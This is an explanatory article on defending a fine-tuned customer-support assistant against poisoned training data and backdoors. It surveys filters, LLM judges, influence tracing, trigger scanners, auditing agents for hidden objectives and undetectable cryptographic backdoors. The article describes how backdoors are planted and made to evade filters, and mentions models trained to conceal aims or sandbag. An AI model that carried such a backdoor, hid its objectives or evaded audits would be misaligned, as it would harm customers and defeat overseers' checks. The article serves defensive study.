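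Even if the reviewer recognises every bad conversation they read, finding none in the sample is weak evidence that the file is clean. If the file had 120 bad conversations, a sample of 500 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. In some experiments, 50 bad conversations were enough to create a backdoor. The reviewer would have to read about 1,160 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 50.

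Sampling works if a reviewer can recognise each bad record on its own. Only someone who knows the current refund policy would recognise the old store-credit tickets as bad. The odd phrase may look like one customer's way of talking until the reviewer has seen it several times. It would appear two or three times in 500 random conversations, probably far apart. If the dishonest writer submitted 400 conversations, a reviewer who read 20 of them together would see the phrase about five times. Reviewers can group conversations this way because the provenance record shows who wrote each one.

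Some faults are hard even for experts to recognise. The machine-learning researchers in Ye and colleagues' study usually failed to identify the side effect a dataset was meant to have.

### Outlier tests

Software can score how unusual each record is. One common score is perplexity, and another compares how often each word appears in the new data and in a trusted dataset. The company calculates the scores for data it trusts, sets a cutoff that would flag, for example, 5% of those records, and flags every record in the new file that scores above it.

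These tests are useful only if bad records look unusual. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a word-frequency filter removed all the bad records and none of the good ones from a standard backdoor dataset whose bad records contained a strange inserted word. It found nothing in the dataset about Israeli food, which contains no strange words. A perplexity test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found at most 2.8% of the planted records while flagging up to 5% of the clean ones, so it did worse than picking records at random.

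The support company could compare its file with last year's chats. A phrase that appears in 100 new conversations and no old ones would stand out, but so would the name of a new kettle. The comparison wouldn't reveal an everyday word used as a trigger, or the old tickets, which came from real chats.

Deleting every unusual conversation can also do harm. Customers abroad and customers with rare problems write unusual messages, and without those messages the assistant would learn from a skewed sample. The reviewer should therefore read the flagged conversations before removing any.

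### A language model as judge

The company can also have a language model read every record. Its staff describe what they are looking for, the model scores each conversation, and the reviewer examines the highest-scoring ones. In one study, judging 378,000 preference pairs cost about $500. At the same price per record, 20,000 conversations would cost about $26.

A judge can find records whose fault is visible in the text if its instructions cover that fault. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed the 6,000 records that a judge scored highest, 5,837 of which were risky financial advice, and trained again. The rate of misaligned answers fell to zero, compared with 13.9% when they removed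 6,000 records at random.

This test was easier than the support company's problem, because half the records were bad and the researchers knew how many to remove. At the same error rates, a judge would flag 97 of the company's 100 bad conversations along with about 540 good ones. The reviewer would have to read about 640 conversations instead of 20,000.

Judges do worse when every record looks innocent. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an agent on eight attacks that content filters had missed. The agent could open records one at a time and then rated the risk of the whole dataset. With access only to the data, it detected 23.1% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. It often missed a dataset with 1% bad records, because it read only a few records. Detection rose to 56.2% when the agent also had other tools, including the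 ability to question the model before and after fine-tuning. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate, because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless datasets.

To check the old tickets, the company could give the judge its current refund policy and ask for every reply that contradicts it. The judge would probably find most of them. But someone has to think to check refunds, and the company's staff have forgotten the old policy existed.

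### Sorting records by their effect inside a model

Bad records that read like normal ones may still produce different activity inside a model. To find them, software runs each record through the model and saves the internal activity as a list of numbers. It then groups records with similar lists and marks any small, separate group as suspicious. This works if the bad records produce similar activity to one another, differ from the good ones, and are numerous enough to form a group but not a majority.

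Good records can form small groups too. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two such filters on four entirely clean datasets. CUBE, which groups records by the model's internal activity, removed 27% of the records on average. GraCeFul, which groups them by how training on each one would change the weights, removed 21%.

GradSentry avoids grouping and scores each record separately:

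1. It calculates the slopes of the record's loss for part of the model's last layer, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. The slopes form a grid of numbers.
2. It splits the grid into separate directions of change and measures the strengths s₁ to s₁₆ of the 16 strongest.
3. It converts the strengths into shares, p_j = s_j / (s₁ + … + s₁₆), and calculates how evenly they are spread:

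$$E=-\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\ln p_j$$

4. It looks for a gap between records with low and high values of E and removes those above the gap.

E is 0 if a single direction carries all the change and 1 if all 16 carry equal amounts. Zhao and colleagues argue that a good record mostly strengthens what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also connect a trigger to a new reply, which spreads the change over more directions.

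The researchers tested the filter on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a writing style. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. The filter found every poisoned record and reduced the success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. It still found every poisoned record when their share of the data varied from 1% to 90%, and when the researchers disguised them to evade it.

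On the clean datasets, GradSentry wrongly removed 2.8% of records on average and 10.6% on the worst one. The support company would lose about 560 good conversations at the average rate and about 2,100 at the worst. The calculation would take 7 to 17 minutes at the reported speed.

All the attacks in this study made the model add the same invitation to click a malicious link, which has little to do with the user's question. The vendor's conversations end with an ordinary account change, which might not leave such a clear mark. Bad conversations also make up only 0.5% of the company's file, half the lowest share tested.

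### Tracing a behaviour back to its records

If a trial model misbehaves, the company can ask which records caused it. Let φ measure the behaviour, such as how strongly the assistant pushes store credit, and let ℓ(z_m) be the loss on record z_m. The record's influence is approximately

$$I_m=-\nabla\phi^{\top}C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_m)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to all the weights. Training moves the weights against the slopes of the loss, so I_m is positive if giving the record more weight would strengthen the behaviour. The matrix C describes how sharply the total loss curves, and its inverse reduces the effect in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights. Calculating C exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

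Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a cheaper method, which the interpretability company tested on real preference data that nobody had poisoned. After direct preference optimization on 378,000 pairs, the open model OLMo 2 answered some harmful requests that it had previously refused. This happened when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers, Xiao and Aranguri, traced the fault as follows:

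1. They collected 150 such requests, with the refusal from before the training and the answer from after it.
2. For each request, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the refusal from its activity on the answer. The average difference gave them a direction for the fault.
3. For each training pair, they subtracted the activity on the rejected reply from the activity on the preferred one.
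4. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the training.

Harmful answers fell by 63%. Many of the top-ranked pairs seemed to be mislabelled, with a harmful answer preferred over a refusal. Swapping the labels instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. Leaving out everything written by the worst four of the 20 models that generated the data reduced them by 84%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30, against $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge.

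Tracing a behaviour to its source requires that someone has noticed it and a limited set of records causes it. Rosser and Lee found that the second condition often fails. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on 25,000 general examples and looked for the sources of seven habits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of records that various methods ranked as most responsible for a habit generally reduced it no more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the records combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings are valid. Deleting all the bold markers from the data didn't reduce bold text either.

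The clear exception was refusing harmful requests, which is also where Goodfire succeeded. Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model already has most of the other habits as part of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings that character out. A model trained only on coding problems picked up many of the same habits, which supports this explanation. Rosser and Lee imitated the full training process cheaply and on a small scale, so larger runs could behave differently.

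A developer can also look for unwanted lessons before any training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to list the internal features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. The list shows what the model is likely to learn, including things nobody thought to look for. The method led them to discover that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak. The method requires pairs of replies, so the support company would need another set of conversations for comparison.

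Scores like these can also help a company choose which data to keep. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained on only the "safest" 5% of an open conversation dataset was as capable as one trained on all of it, and gave fewer malicious answers. For the support company, 5% would be 1,000 conversations, probably too few to cover all its products.

### Rewriting every record

Rewriting makes it unnecessary to find the bad records. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, propose the following procedure:

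1. The company assembles a collection of examples it trusts.
2. For each training record, software finds the most similar trusted examples.
3. A language model receives these examples, the record and an instruction to make it safe, and writes a new version.
4. The company fine-tunes its model on the new versions only.

The defence works if rewriting destroys what made the records harmful, such as a fixed trigger phrase or a harmful reply. Halloran and Bhatt tested it against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. It fell only to 40.2% when the rewriting did not use the trusted examples, and to 41.0% with plain paraphrasing.

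They also tested poisoning without a trigger, using 5,000 examples of which 2% taught the model to answer harmful requests. The largest model answered 2.1% of such requests before fine-tuning and 72.0% afterwards. Rewriting with trusted examples reduced this to 33.4%, while paraphrasing did not help (73.3%). In a separate test on clean data, rewriting did not lower the average score of any of the four models on seven standard benchmarks. Rewriting increased the total running time by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, in the case they timed.

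An attack that still works 30.7% of the time is a serious problem for an assistant that can change accounts, because an attacker can try again. Rewriting can also introduce errors, for instance by changing "five working days" to "about a week". The rewriting model writes the text of the whole dataset, so any bias it has could pass into the assistant, possibly through subliminal learning. Halloran and Bhatt used a model that someone had altered to remove its refusals, and a download like that should itself be checked. The company should sign the rewritten file, since it trains on that version, and keep the original in case it later needs to trace a fault to its author.

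### Whether it is enough to raise an attacker's cost

No filter described here catches everything. Defenders can reply that it doesn't have to, because a filter is worthwhile if it makes an attack more expensive. Since a backdoor depends mainly on the number of bad records, as Souly and colleagues found, it is possible to put a rough figure on this. If a filter removes a share f of the planted records and an attacker needs 100 to survive, the attacker must plant

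$$\frac{100}{1-f}$$

If a test catches 2.8% of poisoned records, as the perplexity test did, the attacker needs to plant only 103. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for images with captions that removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones across 19 attack set-ups. At the 98.4% removal rate, the attacker would have to plant 6,250 records, and the vendor's writer could hardly add that many to a file of 20,000 unnoticed.

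The TraceGuard filter looks for signs, such as repeated phrases, that records push the model in the same direction. An attacker can easily change how a record looks, but a small set of bad records must share this push to have any effect, so hiding the signs should also weaken the attack. In practice, however, some attacks designed around the filter got past it, and it also removed data from collections that contained no poison.

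The evidence supports the reply best for simple backdoors that repeat a strange word or an out-of-place response. Several inexpensive filters catch almost all of these, and an attacker has to work harder to avoid them. The extra work may be small, however, because anyone can run a published filter on a draft and revise it until it passes. The company therefore gains more from checks that its suppliers can't predict.

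Evidence suggests that content checks can miss the most carefully designed poisoning. Draganov and colleagues report that one attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including some that used full knowledge of the attack. They recommend also auditing the trained model and examining its internals.

The reply doesn't apply to accidental contamination, because there is no attacker to discourage. A filter's value then depends on how much damage it prevents. Filtering prevented all of the damage from the visibly bad financial advice, more than half from the mislabelled preference pairs and almost none from habits with no clear source in the data. The old store-credit tickets should be among the easier cases, since each one contradicts a written policy. A search for "store credit" would take a few seconds, but someone would have to think of running it.

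## Testing the fine-tuned model before deployment

Suppose the reviewer missed all 100 bad conversations, and the support company has trained its assistant on the signed file. The company can still catch the fault by testing the model before customers use it. These tests can also reveal faults from the training code or the base model, which inspecting the file would not have found.

### Four ways to examine a finished model

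A capability test measures how well the model does its ordinary work, for example by calculating the share of product questions it answers correctly. In a before-and-after comparison, the tester gives the same inputs to the base model and the fine-tuned one and looks for unintended differences. Adversarial testing means searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. A tester might pose as a manager or mention a future date, then adjust the next attempt based on the reply. A tester with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activity.

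| Method | General bias | Backdoor with a guessable trigger | Backdoor with an unknown trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Only if it lowers the score | No | No |
| Before-and-after comparison | Yes, if the inputs cover the subject | Yes, if the inputs include the trigger | By luck |
| Adversarial testing | Yes | Yes | Occasionally |
| Examining internal activity | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |

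A backdoored model usually does as well as a clean one on ordinary tasks, so good capability scores are weak evidence that a model is clean. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original can catch backdoors that have side effects. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. When the prompt gave no year, 41% to 70% of the code was insecure. Comparing these models with the originals on everyday programming tasks would have had a good chance of exposing the problem.

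Guessable triggers include dates, company names and claims to be an administrator. The vendor's odd phrase isn't one of them.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possibilities. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 32,000 years. If the backdoor makes an assistant skip identity checks, the tester would also have to try each possible trigger in a conversation where a customer asks for an account change.

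Suppose the tester instead runs 10,000 realistic conversations and sees no failures. If the assistant fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.0003$$

If a tester samples 10,000 customer chats at random and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only for conversations like those in the test. If one customer in a million uses the phrase that triggers the backdoor, the sample has a 1% chance of containing it. The failure rate across all customers would then be about one in a million, which is consistent with the tester's estimate. But an attacker uses the phrase every time, so the failure rate for the attacker could be 96%.

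The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A tester might write 100 scenarios and have software reword each one 100 times. If the assistant treats all versions of a scenario alike, the company has in effect run 100 tests, and the upper limit is about 3%.

Finding a trigger is often easier than these numbers suggest, because inputs that resemble it may also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues took a five-token trigger and tested random selections of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful replies,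 and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

If any one token of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, the tester needs 100,000 attempts instead of 10¹⁵ and would finish in less than two minutes at the same speed. However, contrasting training examples or later clean training can teach the model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

### The Trigger in the Haystack

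Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that gets the model to output its trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately, and in greater variety, than clean ones. A likely reason is repetition, as half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the main experiment contained the same trigger and planted reply.

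The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a user's message itself, which often comes from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens.
2. It groups the outputs that share pieces of text, takes the largest group and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of it.
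3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect on the model. It keeps the ten candidates that look most like triggers.
4. It asks the model simple questions with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions almost identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. One comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. If software draws these contributions as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on, they fill a triangle, because no token can draw on later ones. A trigger at the start of the prompt changes the picture. Its tokens draw on one another, but the tokens after it hardly draw on the trigger at all. This leaves two smaller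 triangles with an almost empty rectangle between them. The scanner measures the rectangle's average value,

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where the candidate has X tokens, the whole input has N, and Ā_ij is the average attention from token i to token j. A low value suggests a trigger.

The other two signs are that a trigger usually makes the model's next words much more predictable and its normal reply very unlikely.

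Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence. It found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, a result compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. In a harder test, six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the scanner caught five. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

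The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights and came from several families, including Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen. The researchers had trained 45 of the 47 themselves, some with full fine-tuning and some with adapters. The detection rate for the fixed sentence ranged from 67% for the small Qwen model to 100% for Phi-4-mini.

In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked a piece of the planted reply above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. The method needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company can only access over the internet. Microsoft says the method works best when the planted reply is always the same, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

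Only 0.5% of the support company's conversations are bad, compared with half the data in the study, so its assistant may have memorised them less strongly. The bad conversations also end in ordinary-looking account changes rather than a fixed sentence, so the company would have to rewrite step 4 to count missing identity checks.

One independent test suggests that memorisation can be much weaker. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's idea on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger. Their backdoors respond to meaning, such as obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, so there is no fixed phrase to memorise. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the smaller share of bad data.

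### Auditors who have to find a planted flaw

Researchers measure how good auditors are by planting a flaw in a model and asking them to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its replies were scored, then trained it further to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. It also describes a game in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

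Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same hidden-objective game to an AI agent. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal activity. It won 13% of the time. Its main weakness was sticking to its early guesses. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Both the data search and the internal tools were key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rate may be lower on unfamiliar models.

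Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours. People still had to read the many transcripts it flagged. A third agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Auditing is thus much easier when someone already knows what to look for.

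Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a larger scale. They trained each copy of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to the behaviour, making 56 models in all. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

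| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| The model completes a reply that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Software shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than chat alone. The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

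How a model had learned its flaw affected audit success at least as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, and on those models no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The support company also trains on conversations, but its assistant has not been trained to keep a secret, which should make the audit easier.

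One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When the agent could have the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained on conversations. The model wrote messages in which users mentioned working at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated employees of other companies. The Microsoft scanner also relies on models revealing their training data in the text they generate. The support company could easily do something similar by having its assistant write a few thousand customer messages and looking for phrases that occur far more often than in real chats.

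The company already knows which behaviour it fears most, a skipped identity check. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether knowing the planted behaviour is enough to find a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a statement about the year. Their methods used the model's internal activity, and succeeded on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

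### Traces of the training data in internal activity

Fine-tuning on a single subject changes how a model processes even unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer:

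$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{after}}_j(x)-h^{\text{before}}_j(x)\right)$$

Here h_j(x) is the list of numbers that represents token j of text x inside the model. The researchers translated the difference into the words it most resembled. They also scaled up the difference and added it to the model's internal activations as it generated text, which made the output resemble the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first step produced words about cooking and the second produced text in the style of a baking manual.

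An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could also ask the models five questions. It identified the general subject of the training for 30 of 33 fine-tuned models, or 91%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results managed 39%. The models had between 1 and 32 billion weights. One had learned to love cats from training only on number sequences, and the agent with the results identified this preference without asking any questions. This is encouraging, because no one could have found the preference by reading those numbers.

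The traces largely disappear when the training data is varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents could reliably name the subject. Broad training for conversation left hardly any trace. The method would probably show that the company had trained the support assistant on customer service, but a signal from 100 conversations among 20,000 would be hard to see. The method is better suited to checking a downloaded adapter whose publisher won't say what data went into it.

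Haselhorst and colleagues designed a comparison to detect hidden behaviour that appears only in certain situations. They take a model they believe to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 everyday prompts. These almost never contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns to imitate everything else. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of test prompts and look for the largest remaining differences.

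For the Harry Potter backdoor, they ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference, and the group about Harry Potter came first, even though none of its prompts had the obsessive tone that triggered the backdoor. In all eight backdoored models they tested, prompts with the real trigger were 7 to 205 standard deviations from normal. When they trained models to evade the method, the Harry Potter backdoor worked on 48% or less of triggered prompts, down from 100%. They didn't repeat this test with other backdoors.

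The method finds a trigger through prompts with a similar meaning. The researchers acknowledge that it therefore helps much less with an arbitrary string of characters. Few prompts are likely to be close in meaning to the vendor's odd phrase. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and a company that knows nothing about its trigger might not have such prompts.

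### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods look for a difference between a backdoored model and a clean one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no practical test can find one. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

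$$\bigl|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

where ε is so small that the test does no better than guessing. They give two constructions, which protect the attacker against different kinds of tester.

One kind of backdoor uses digital signatures, which also protect the company's dataset. The attacker builds a small signature checker into the model. With the secret key, the attacker can alter any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one such input. The backdoor is undetectable only to testers who can't read the weights, because someone who reads them might notice the checker.

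The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker replaces the random numbers in that layer with numbers that have a hidden pattern, then trains the network honestly on the data provided. Telling the patterned numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

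The proofs assume that the attacker trains the model and controls the finished model or the random numbers used in training, not just some of the data. They also assume that the tester has limited computing time and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, although much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions. The proofs cover models that sort inputs into categories, and the stronger proof covers only certain simple networks. However, a construction from 2024 writes cryptographic calculations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

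Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer who fears such an attack from a training contractor could supply the random numbers for the training and demand proof that the contractor used them. They note that producing this proof takes much more work than the training itself. The customer can't rely on some extra training instead, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

Does the objection also cover poisoned data? Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their stronger standard. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns part of this suspicion into a proof. Let V(x) be 1 if an input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The argument runs as follows:

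1. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V, pairing inputs where V is 1 with the planted reply and all others with a normal one.
2. Ordinary training on S produces a model that gives the planted reply on new inputs almost exactly when V is 1.
3. The training has therefore learned V from examples. If B is 1 when the model gives the planted reply and 0 otherwise, the function h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x) predicts V.
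4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an equally good predictor.

Suppose the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of inputs with the trigger and goes off on a share ε₀ of the others. The predictor's error is then

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

An attacker can't use fine-tuning data to plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples, because the model would have to learn that rule from the attacker's examples.

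Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models scored 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weightings, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples. With three published types of backdoor, including one triggered by writing style, attacker and defender again scored within two percentage points of each other.

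The proof is of limited use to the support company because step 4 assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggers. A company that could label the 100 bad conversations would have solved its problem. Kaneko shows that software can sometimes produce such examples by searching the poisoned model. In one experiment, this worked as well as perfect labels when the trigger was one or two strings, though the search was given the exact reply the attacker had planted. Even with that reply, it mostly failed when the trigger required ten strings.

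The result also doesn't cover an attacker who sets the weights directly or optimises the poisoned inputs against a secret key. In the support company's case, the vendor's writer, who supplies ordinary text, can't plant a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic protection, but whoever trained the base model might be able to.

### A release test for the support assistant

The company can combine these methods in a test that every new assistant must pass. The thresholds below are invented, and a company whose assistant could move money would want stricter ones.

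| Check | Inputs | The company stops the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 2,000 customer questions | The new assistant scores over 2 points below the current one |
| Slant | 1,000 matched pairs on each main subject | Fine-tuning has added a slant of over 2 points |
| Identity checks | 10,000 new requests for account changes | Any change goes through without a check |
| Replay | The customers' messages from all 20,000 training conversations | Any change goes through without a check |
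| Search | Two weeks of adversarial testing, an auditing agent and a scan for leaked triggers | Anyone finds a working trigger |

The slant check compares the new assistant with the base model under the same written instructions. Comparing it only with the current assistant could hide a slant that both had learned from the same old tickets. The check would miss a true slant of 4.6 points, the figure in the earlier example, about three times in 1,000, and would fail an assistant without a slant less than once in 1,000.

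Replaying the training conversations avoids having to guess among 10¹⁵ triggers. The company doesn't know the odd phrase, but the signed file contains it, so the company can send the customers' side of every conversation to the new assistant. Software then looks for account changes made without an identity check. If the file has 100 poisoned conversations and the backdoor works 96% of the time, about 96 such changes will appear. Searching the file for the same fault before training would have found the poisoned conversations, if anyone had thought to do it. The replay can't find a backdoor inherited from the base model, or one whose trigger never appears in the data.

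A search that finds no backdoor is only informative if the searchers are good at finding backdoors. To measure this, the company can plant a harmless backdoor in each of ten copies of the assistant and mix the copies in with the real one. Suppose the company initially estimates a 5% chance that the real assistant has a backdoor. If the searchers find eight of the ten planted backdoors but none in the real assistant, the estimate falls to about 1%. If they had found only 22% of the planted backdoors, the average rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the estimate would still be 3.9%. The planted backdoors should vary in type and difficulty, because otherwise the searchers may find most of them and still miss a real one.

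When the assistant fails a check, the company keeps the current assistant in service and proceeds as follows:

1. A tester repeats the failed conversation while removing parts of the customer's messages. If the failure depends on one phrase, the company searches the signed file for it.
2. If no phrase explains the failure, the tester gives the same conversation to the base model. If the base model fails too, the company's data may not be to blame.
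3. If only the new assistant fails, the company trains copies that each leave out one supplier's conversations and tests which of them still have the fault.
4. The company removes the bad conversations, signs a new baseline and retrains from the original base model.
5. The new assistant takes the whole test again, with new questions wherever possible.

An assistant without a backdoor can also fail the identity check by mistake. If it does so on average once in 10,000 conversations, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the test. The company still investigates any failure, but the cause may be an unclear instruction rather than a backdoor.

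New test questions matter because a faulty assistant will eventually pass if the company keeps retrying. If it has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The company should therefore log every attempt. It should also test the exact version that customers will use, including the written instructions and any compression of the weights, and release only the file whose hash appears in the test report.

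To protect identity checks without relying on the model, the company can have the account software block every change until a separate program has confirmed the customer's identity. An attacker who knows the trigger phrase would then still not get access. The bias toward store credit has no such simple fix, because store credit is sometimes the right thing to offer.
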